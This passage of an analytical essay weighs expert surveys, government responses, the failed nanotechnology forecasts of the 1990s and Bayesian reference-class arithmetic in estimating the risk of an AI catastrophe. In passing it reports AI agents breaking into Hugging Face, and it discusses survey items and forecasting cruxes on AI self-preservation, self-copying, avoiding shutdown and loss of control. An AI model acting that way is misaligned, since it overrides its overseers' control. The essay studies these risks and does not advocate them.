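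A newer and larger survey gives a different impression. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. Only 3 per cent of answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" concerned existential risk. Another 4 per cent were about aligning or controlling AI, which is arguably the same worry at an earlier stage. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent, followed by careless misuse, misinformation and lost jobs. The survey had no question about the probability of extinction, but it did have one about risks and benefits, and 87 per cent thought the benefits were at least as large as the risks.

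O'Donovan's team and Grace disagree over whose sample is better. The team invited 99,516 people and reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, while Grace put it at 4 per cent. Both figures are correct, because 7.6 per cent counts the 7,595 people who opened the survey and 4 per cent counts only the responses in the final analysis. Grace's own survey had a response rate of 15 per cent, which is about twice as high as 7.6 per cent, the fairer comparison because her figure includes anyone who answered at least one question.

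The two results are also compatible. Someone who thinks AI is certain to flood the internet with lies and has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity can reasonably name the lies as their main worry. O'Donovan's survey shows that most researchers don't think about catastrophe first, but it can't show that they consider it impossible.

Both surveys are old by the standards of AI. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new poll in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. They could favour this because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks, so the poll does not provide an up-to-date estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

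### From an open letter to government institutes

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the alarm about AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it" and proposed international measures. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that he treated the statement as the view of experts in general, when experts were deeply divided.

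That November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". No comparable group of governments ever endorsed the fear of gray goo. But the declaration covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, so a government could sign it without expecting to lose control of AI.

Britain also turned a taskforce with £100 million of initial funding into the first public AI safety institute, which tests advanced models. The United States, Japan and several other countries set up their own. An international panel under Bengio began reviewing the evidence, much as climate scientists do for governments. The second full edition of its *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, involved more than 100 experts and advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international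 organisations. The report described wide disagreement about how likely people were to lose control of AI, and concluded that the systems of the time were not yet capable enough to cause it. By contrast, the disputed machine had no serious support on the nanotechnology review panels.

Company leaders have become more explicit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as estimating the chance of "doom" at 10 to 25 per cent, though the people on its list do not all mean the same thing by the word. At Davos in 2026, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind both said they would prefer slower development but doubted that countries could agree on it, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), said that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then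 grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them.

After Coxon's resignation in September, other well-known researchers supported the warning. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

### Do the experts count as separate witnesses?

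Christiano has belonged to the same intellectual circle as Yudkowsky for years, so his support is weaker evidence than a stranger's would be. The same may be true of many others. Fisher and Severini credit Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* with hugely influencing elite opinion about the danger of AI. If most worried researchers got their estimates from Bostrom, or from someone who had read him, a survey of them mostly measures how widely his views have spread.

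If the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, the average of *n* people's estimates is only as informative as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. For 1,321 researchers and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten. Adding more respondents hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in this case.

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put Grace's question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a far narrower spread than among researchers. Developers train their models on much the same human writing, so this result should not be treated as agreement among 241 experts. The wide spread among human researchers at least suggests that they are not all repeating one figure.

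In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in AI, about a tenth of those he had emailed. The least worried tended to know the least about AI safety research. For example, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on.

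Field concluded that better explanation of these ideas should come first. His data fit that conclusion, but they fit equally well if people who already worry about AI are the ones who read about its dangers, or if the literature persuades its readers without being right. A survey of theologians would also find that belief in God goes with knowledge of theology. Field's worried group was slightly less familiar with machine learning itself, which makes it harder to attribute their worry to greater expertise.

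Some experts have reasons that come from their own work. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had come to think digital minds might be a better form of intelligence than biological ones, because many copies of a model can learn different things and share all of it at once. Hinton helped to invent the neural networks he was describing, and other specialists can assess his argument. But he has also said that optimists and pessimists differ mostly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

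Sceptical opinion is no more independent. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) recalls a 2017 meeting at Asilomar in California attended by people from industry, academics like himself, and futurists. One futurist sat down beside him and immediately asked when he expected the intelligence explosion. The academics disliked such talk because earlier generations of AI researchers had overpromised and ruined the field's reputation. Their caution was a sensible response to that history, but because they shared it, it would have made many of them wrong in the same direction.

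A survey of thousands is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, whichever side cites it. It is still evidence that belief in the danger has spread far beyond the 1990s circles, to people able to find flaws in that belief.

### Who gains from the alarm?

Many people suspect the companies' motives. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has imposed the story of human extinction on the public. In his view, it has cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand, and warnings of doom reinforce that myth. The investor Marc Andreessen has accused some company heads of wanting regulation that would protect them from start-ups and free, openly published models. Some AI companies are also likely to sell shares to the public soon, which gives them a financial reason to make the technology sound powerful.

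The chemists who dismissed assemblers had interests as well. They wanted public money for nanoscale science, and a frightened public might have demanded restrictions on it. Smalley would have had a motive to reject gray goo even if he had been less sure about the chemistry. He has been right so far, though, so an interest in a claim is a reason to check it but doesn't show whether it is true.

Conitzer doubts that any company would market a product by saying how much damage it could do. This dismisses the strategy a bit too quickly, because a product that might conquer the world sounds like a good investment. But the strategy has obvious drawbacks. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported for the Associated Press on a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten called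 it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. A company that only wanted customers would hardly encourage these views.

Coxon addressed the suspicion in the thread announcing his resignation, which Zeteo reprinted. He wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt", and said that executives and senior researchers sounded more frightened in private than in the press. Outsiders can't verify what people say in private, but they can more easily check what people give up. Coxon left a job at one of the most valuable companies in the industry, and OpenAI paused part of its work on advanced models after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

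Andreessen's accusation applies better to company heads than to everyone else. More than three quarters of O'Donovan's respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and Grace recruited hers through academic publications. These researchers may gain grants and attention from excitement about AI, but few would profit from a cartel. Self-interest is a good reason to give little weight to an executive's exact probability of catastrophe, but it does not explain why so many academics consider catastrophe possible.

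### What governments were responding to

Government attention deserves less weight than either side usually gives it, because publicity can easily produce an official inquiry, as it did with nanotechnology. A prince's reported worries led to the British study, and Congress ordered research on self-replicating machines that almost no chemists thought possible. In the AI case, Guterres was also responding to an open letter.

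Governments also have many reasons to care about AI that are unrelated to extinction, so their budgets and new institutes don't show how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. In the Associated Press poll, Americans were about as keen for the government to protect workers as to keep AI under control. When Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers stressed weapons, cyberattacks and crime. A few months later, the United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name too.

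Officials do seem to take the idea seriously when asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* found that most respondents expected roughly human-level AI within a few years, and that a sizeable minority feared losing control of it. But if defence officials base their views on the same newspapers everyone else reads, those views are not new evidence about how AI systems behave.

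The institutes' work matters more than the fact that governments created them. Their staff can examine a model before its public release and publish what they find, even if it embarrasses the company or the minister. No government could have set up a laboratory to test assemblers, because no assemblers existed. It also matters somewhat that the present US administration has kept a testing body while opposing a slowdown. In September it answered the companies, "We can't pause", arguing that China would not, so it had little to gain from exaggerating the danger.

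### Whether specialists accept the mechanism

Fear of gray goo depended on the self-copying assembler, which most experts on building molecules thought was impossible or too speculative to plan for. An AI catastrophe requires more steps. AI would have to surpass people, perhaps by improving itself, then act against their interests and resist correction. Field asked about several of these steps separately in his survey. The last three columns of the table give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

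| Statement | Share of all who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing methods can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
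| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The row on self-preservation is the most surprising. Safety researchers agreed with the statement only slightly more than academics and engineers did, although it is one of the strangest-sounding claims in the argument. The groups disagreed much more about whether people could simply switch such a system off. The field appears to be split mainly over whether people could cope with the danger, and less over whether AI could develop dangerous drives at all. Safety researchers made up less than a tenth of a small sample, however, so their averages are rough.

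The first row was the weakest point in the case for concern. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, in which 76 per cent of 475 members of the main American association for AI research thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. A specialist could therefore accept the rest of the argument and still think there was plenty of time.

That position has become harder to hold. Conitzer says it is now very hard to find a concrete task that AI researchers confidently say machines won't manage soon. As an ordinary user, he asked a commercial AI system to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so after one short prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. This was a crude working example of a machine building another machine of its own kind, which the nanotechnologists never had. It was nothing like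 a runaway process, though, because the new model was far worse than the system that made it.

Conitzer does not think specialists understand what would happen if AI improved itself. At an AI safety meeting in October 2026, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which companies could safely let it do so. The suggestions ranged from fixing weak computer security to preventing AI from sending out probes to take over the universe. He attributed this range to people imagining completely different outcomes, from a better version of today's AI to something whose thinking no human could follow. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to reason coherently about the question.

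Nobody polled chemists in 2003 as Grace later polled AI researchers, so more of them may have privately believed in assemblers than the official reviews suggest. Even so, anyone who deferred to the specialists at the time would have ignored gray goo. AI researchers today are split over the danger, and their median estimate, given before most of the recent progress, was a 5% chance of catastrophe.

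## How far a record of failed forecasts should move an estimate

Someone who accepts the median AI researcher's estimate of 5 per cent should probably lower it after learning how badly the 1990s futurists forecast nanotechnology and life extension. How far they should lower it depends on whether they treat that record as a count of past cases, a reason to distrust certain people, or the basis of a rival forecast to average with their own.

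Narayanan and Kapoor would object that no number is justified. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows which assumptions greatly affect the estimate and which barely matter. Many of the inputs below are unmeasured values used only to illustrate how a calculation works.

### Counting failures

If something has had *n* chances to happen and never has, the simplest estimate of its rate is 0/*n*, or zero, which is the success rate taw gave. That can't be right when *n* is small. If an odd-looking coin lands tails on both of two tosses, you can't conclude that it never lands heads.

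Statisticians usually deal with this by starting from a prior over the unknown rate. A common choice is the Beta distribution, whose parameters *a* and *b* act as counts of imaginary earlier successes and failures. After *s* successes in *n* real cases, the expected rate is (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Setting both parameters to 1 treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. If there are no successes, the expected rate is then 1/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's rule. Freitas-Groff's formula for threatening inventions, 0.5/(*n* + 1), comes from setting both parameters to 0.5, which puts more of the starting weight on rates near 0 and 1.

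| Failures, with no successes | Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Laplace's rule | True rate at which such a run would be a 1-in-100 fluke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 25% | 90% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 10% | 44% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The choice of formula changes the estimate by at most a factor of two, while going from eight failures to 80 changes it eight- or ninefold. The last column shows that a short list of failures rules out little. Even if forecasts of this kind came true 40 per cent of the time, eight in a row would still fail more than once in a hundred tries.

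Suppose the 1990s futurists made eight large forecasts that failed. Because they bundled their beliefs, several of these failures may come from one mistake. If the eight count as only two independent failures, the Beta estimate rises from 5.6 to 17 per cent. A sceptic can add independent cases, such as Baldwin's forecast about bombers or Ehrlich's about famines, but those have less in common with forecasts about AI.

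Both formulas also work against the sceptic, because they start from an expected rate of 50 per cent, which is far too high for the end of the world. If a sect has wrongly announced the end of the world on eight dates, the Beta formula still gives its ninth date a 5.6 per cent chance.

A more realistic calculation starts from a person's existing estimate, *m*, and gives it the weight of *N* past cases. After *n* failures, the estimate falls to *m* × *N*/(*N* + *n*). If the starting estimate is 5 per cent and is little more than a hunch, with the weight of one case, eight failures reduce it to about 0.6 per cent. With the weight of eight cases it falls to 2.5 per cent, and with the weight of 80 it falls only to 4.5 per cent. If the eight failures are counted as two, the estimate with the weight of eight cases falls only to 4 per cent. The same record should therefore greatly lower the estimate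 of a person with a vague impression of AI, and lower that of a person who has studied the systems much less. This calculation still assumes that AI forecasts share one underlying success rate with the old ones, which is the point in dispute.

### Extinctions that nobody survives to record

Nobody could survive to record an extinction, which matters for estimates of natural disasters too. In *Anthropic shadow* (2010), Ćirković and the same two veterans of the Extropians list, Sandberg and Bostrom, argued that this gap in the record leads people to systematically underestimate how often catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions happen. The shadow is the set of histories that nobody could find in their own past, because no observers would be left afterwards. An earlier toy model, in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), included an "anthropic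 overconfidence parameter" for the same effect.

Tegmark and Bostrom gave an extreme example in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, which discusses fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Life on Earth has lasted nearly four billion years, but this may not show that planet-sterilising disasters are rare. If intelligent observers take billions of years to evolve, they will always find that life on their planet has survived that long, even if a typical region of space loses all its life every thousand years. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for a limit on the risk that did not rely on Earth's survival.

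Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, thinks the whole idea is a mistake. In his example, each generation faces a chance *p* of a supervolcanic eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability *q*. Someone in generation *n* knows *q*, finds signs of *k* past eruptions and wants to estimate *p*. The probability of exactly that history, with life surviving throughout, is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k*

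where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to place *k* eruptions among *n* generations. The luck of surviving appears only in the last factor, *q*^*k*, which does not contain *p*. It can't favour one eruption rate over another, so the survivor should estimate *p* from the observed frequency, just as if the eruptions were heads on a coin. Thomas compares it to tossing a coin near a dog that sometimes barks when it sees heads. Once the tosser has counted the heads, the dog's silence adds nothing about the coin.

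The anthropic shadow looks convincing because half of the argument for it is true, in that survivors' geological records can understate the danger. If, for illustration, each generation has a 10 per cent chance of an eruption (*p*) and life has a 10 per cent chance of surviving one (*q*), then in the rare worlds where life lasts, eruptions will have occurred in only about 1.1 per cent of generations, a ninth of the true rate. But life in such a world has only about a 1-in-12,500 chance of lasting 100 generations, compared with 37 per cent in a world where the true rate is 1.1 per cent. A survivor who sees few eruptions should therefore conclude that they almost certainly live in the safer kind of world, and Thomas shows that the two effects cancel. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument about likelihoods, using an analogy with the colour of the sky in place of survival.

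A defender of the anthropic shadow can argue that being alive is not evidence, because nobody could have observed the alternative. Thomas answers with the example of a fisherman whose net has six-inch holes. Normally, catching only big fish with this net is no evidence about whether the pond has small ones. But if somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. The fact that a person could not have had different evidence does not in itself change what the evidence supports. That seems right, and it lets sceptics count failed warnings of extinction as they would other failed forecasts.

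Humanity's long survival is little evidence about AI risk, because it bears on dangers that were present all along, and advanced AI was not. Believers also can't use the anthropic shadow, the fact that no one survives to observe an extinction, to excuse the 1990s record. Anyone alive in 2010 could see that molecular assemblers had not arrived and that no laboratory had come close to building one.

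### Classes that favour upheaval

Freitas-Groff's most alarming reference class was the arrival of a much more intelligent species, and his calculations show how much a rate can depend on small decisions. After humans reached new lands, about half of the species of very large animals there died out, along with about two thirds of the genera. But gorillas and chimpanzees are intelligent too, and he knew of no species that either had wiped out. Averaging the human total over the eight great apes cuts the rate from 50 to 6.25 per cent, and averaging it over some 450 primates cuts it to 0.11 per cent. He also found that when people brought mammals to islands, each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters did not raise it.

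Freitas-Groff gave this class the most weight anyway. He reasoned that most arguments about dangerous AI are really about intelligence, so they should also apply to intelligent animals. He leaned slightly towards thinking its rates were too low for AI, though he noted that humans may get to design AI, whereas mammoths had no say in what humans were like. He also considered governments and corporations, which are in some sense more capable than any individual and, by his average, control roughly a fifth of resources. He used that figure in estimating how much AI will control. That estimate includes good outcomes, since an AI might manage resources for people's benefit.

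Hanson's class of growth modes points even more strongly towards upheaval. His doubling times imply that growth sped up about 150-fold when human hunters appeared, 270-fold with farming and 57-fold with industry. If an economy that doubles every 15 years sped up by one of those factors, it would double every three weeks to three months, somewhat slower than the one or two weeks he gave. Even at three months, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. A sceptic who insists on starting from history can start from these growth modes as legitimately as from the Extropians.

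However, three jumps are a very small sample, and they contain almost no information about extinction. Humanity survived the arrival of farming and of industry. Under the Beta formula, two survivals give a 17 per cent chance of extinction at the next jump, but nearly all of that figure comes from the starting assumption. In both cases, people were also the ones growing faster, so the hunters whose land the farmers took may be a better guide to what happens when something else does.

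### Averaging the class with the case

Many people have a low estimate from a reference class and a higher one from the details of AI, and must combine them. If, for example, the estimates are 1 per cent and 20 per cent, weighting them equally gives 10.5 per cent, while giving the class estimate nine-tenths of the weight gives 2.9 per cent. Another method is to average the logarithms of the odds. The odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 4, so the combined odds are √(1/99 × 1/4), or about 0.05, a probability of 4.8 per cent.

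These methods suit different kinds of doubt. A weighted average of probabilities is correct when a person thinks one of two views is right but does not know which. A one-in-ten chance that the inside view is right about a 20 per cent danger adds 2 percentage points to the estimate, even if the other view puts the danger at zero. Somebody whose estimate is 0.1 per cent must therefore think there is at most a 1-in-200 chance that the inside view is right.

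Averaging log-odds makes more sense when two forecasters are both roughly right but one guesses several times too high and the other several times too low. This method gives very small estimates far more influence than an equal-weight average does. If the other estimate is 20 per cent and the class estimate drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the equal-weight average barely moves, from 10.5 to 10 per cent, while the log-odds average falls from 4.8 to 0.5 per cent.

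Freitas-Groff calculated his overall prior for extinction over fifty years in two ways from the same evidence. The ordinary weighted average across his classes was about 3.8 per cent, and the log-odds version was about 0.03 per cent, less than a hundredth as large. He had to replace the zeros in his data before using log-odds, because a single rate of zero would have made the whole average zero.

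The weighted average is the better choice for the comparison with the 1990s because the main doubt is whether AI belongs with the old failures at all. Their low success rate applies if it does and is nearly irrelevant otherwise. The weight on the class is then the probability that AI belongs in it, which facts about AI can change. Someone who gave the old failures nine-tenths of the weight in 2010, when hardly any of the predicted machines existed, could reasonably give them half after seeing METR's measurements. In the illustration, that would raise the estimate from 2.9 to 10.5 per cent without any change in the class itself.

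### Discounting a witness

Some people worry about AI mainly because somebody they respect is worried. For them, the record is evidence about how reliable that person is. The useful quantity here is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a forecaster warns about 90 per cent of real dangers and 9 per cent of harmless technologies, so that a warning has a likelihood ratio of 10. After a warning, a listener with an illustrative prior of 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49, moves to odds of 10 to 49, or 17 per cent. If the listener then learns that the forecaster has raised many false alarms and actually warns about 45 per cent of harmless technologies, the ratio drops to 2 and the estimate to 3.9 per cent. If the forecaster warns about everything,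 the ratio is 1 and the estimate returns to 2 per cent.

A record of failed forecasts can bring the estimate back down to 2 per cent, but no lower unless the forecaster warns about harmless things more readily than about dangerous ones. If a forecaster were half as likely to warn about a dangerous thing as about a harmless one, a warning would lower the estimate to 1 per cent. An ordinary crank's warnings are merely unrelated to the truth, so they leave the estimate at 2 per cent. Yudkowsky's missed date for nanotechnology can therefore cancel the worry his opinion caused, but it can't justify an estimate lower than the one held before he spoke.

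Two people with the same estimate should therefore react differently to his record if they relied on his word to different degrees. Suppose both started at 2 per cent and are now at 17 per cent, and his word turns out to be worthless. The first person moved entirely because of his word and should return to 2 per cent. The second doubled their odds because of his word and multiplied them by 5 because of test results that anyone can repeat, so they should drop only to 9.3 per cent. A third person who relied on tests alone has no reason to change their estimate.

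A sceptic can easily count the old failures twice, by using the share of such forecasts that came true to set a low estimate and then lowering the estimate again because futurists are unreliable. That share already reflects how unreliable the forecasters were.

Forecasters can gain credibility in the same way. In the 2022 tournament, domain experts gave the four eventual AI results an average probability of 24.6 per cent and superforecasters gave them 9.7 per cent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' for each result gives ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, a reader who had trusted both groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by 65 to 1. But the four results were nearly a single surprise, and counted as one they favour the experts by only about 3 to 1. The superforecasters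 deserve the same allowance for correlated errors as the Extropians.

### Splitting the claim

The probability of an AI catastrophe depends on at least two others, the probability that very capable AI will arrive in the period and the probability that it will cause a catastrophe if it does. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the overall estimate is 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. Raising the first to 0.9 raises the overall estimate to 9 per cent.

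The 1990s record bears mainly on the first figure, because its clearest failures were about timing. AI's progress is much more direct evidence about the same figure. Someone who cut that figure to 0.3 because of the Extropians and has now raised it to 0.9 because of what machines can do has reversed nearly all of the original cut.

The record has far less bearing on the second figure, because no assembler was ever built that could have got out of control. A sceptic can still argue that the second figure depends on the kind of untested reasoning that misled Drexler's circle, which is a fair reason to reduce it somewhat. Halving it, for example, would give a total of 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5 per cent, which is still more than the 3 per cent from before AI's progress. If the second figure stays at 0.1, progress alone can't raise the total above 10 per cent, even if it makes the arrival of capable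 AI certain.

Splitting a claim into more steps tends to lower its estimated probability, which can mislead. If catastrophe requires five things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80 per cent given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe is 33 per cent. With ten such steps it is 11 per cent. But someone could just as easily list five things that must all go right for humanity to survive. At 80 per cent each, the chance of survival is 33 per cent and the chance of catastrophe is 67 per cent. Listing steps is useful only if the estimate also allows for other routes to the same result.

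### When sceptics and worried forecasters compared notes

Forecasters used both kinds of list in a study that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 and published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity this century and eleven who thought it quite likely. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement.

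Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued online and held video calls that paired a sceptic with a worried participant. In the calls they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

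| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% |
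| Extinction, huge loss of life or widespread misery from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

In the study, "existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with either fewer than a million people or almost no economy. This definition excludes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive and productive, so the figures cover only some kinds of AI catastrophe.

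The two groups hardly converged. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement.

Both groups thought that very capable AI would almost certainly arrive this century. Dividing each group's final risk estimate by its probability of such AI gives the implied chance of catastrophe once it exists, about 0.13 per cent for the sceptics and 23 per cent for the worried group. These figures are rough, because a ratio of two medians need not match any one person's view. Still, nearly the whole gap between the groups lies in this chance of catastrophe once such AI exists. The 1990s record provides the least evidence about that part of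 the claim, so a sceptic of this kind could disregard the Extropians and barely change the estimate.

The old futurists' impatience about robots and space colonies is, however, relevant to the sceptics' date of 2450. The sceptics set that date because they expected AI to match people at most mental work long before it could dominate them. They thought a long tail of important tasks would still need humans and that machines would be slow to gain physical skills.

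The cruxes explained very little of the disagreement. Participants and organisers suggested about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance and the median worried participant 25 per cent. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

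Progress in mathematics would have moved the estimates even less. The median sceptic expected to put the risk at 0.12 per cent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10 per cent if it did not. The worried group expected its estimate to be slightly lower if AI solved them. So by the participants' own figures, AI's recent proofs should barely change their disagreement.

Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds. If superforecasters as a group became more worried by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would move to 1 per cent, and if they did not, to 0.02 per cent. The worried group's estimate would fall to 6 per cent if respected safety researchers became less worried. Deferring to peers may be sensible, since trusted colleagues usually change their minds for a reason. But it also means that the eleven estimates on each side are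 far from independent, and that the sceptics' estimates, like the worried group's, depend partly on deference.

Readers drew stronger conclusions in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One suggested that the worried group relied on longer arguments because it had to explain why the future would break with the past, while sceptics could just point to history. Another replied that this did not make long arguments any more reliable, and that if the case for concern could not persuade forecasters with excellent records to put the risk at even 1 or 2 per cent, that was a very strong sign it was not good enough.

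The reply is too strong. Sceptics' failure to change their minds is evidence against an argument only if a sound argument would have changed them, and in eight weeks hardly any argument changed anyone's mind on either side. Superforecasters had also been less accurate than the experts about AI progress. Their resistance deserves a likelihood ratio somewhat below 1, which would lower a 20 per cent estimate, but lowering it to 0.12 per cent would take a ratio of about 1 to 200.

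The study was small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so it can't show how opinion divides more widely. But it does show that the two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics began with a world that usually changes slowly, and the worried group with the large mammals that died out after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill off a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years, and the worried group to the claim that people would go on living safely beside machines more intelligent than themselves.
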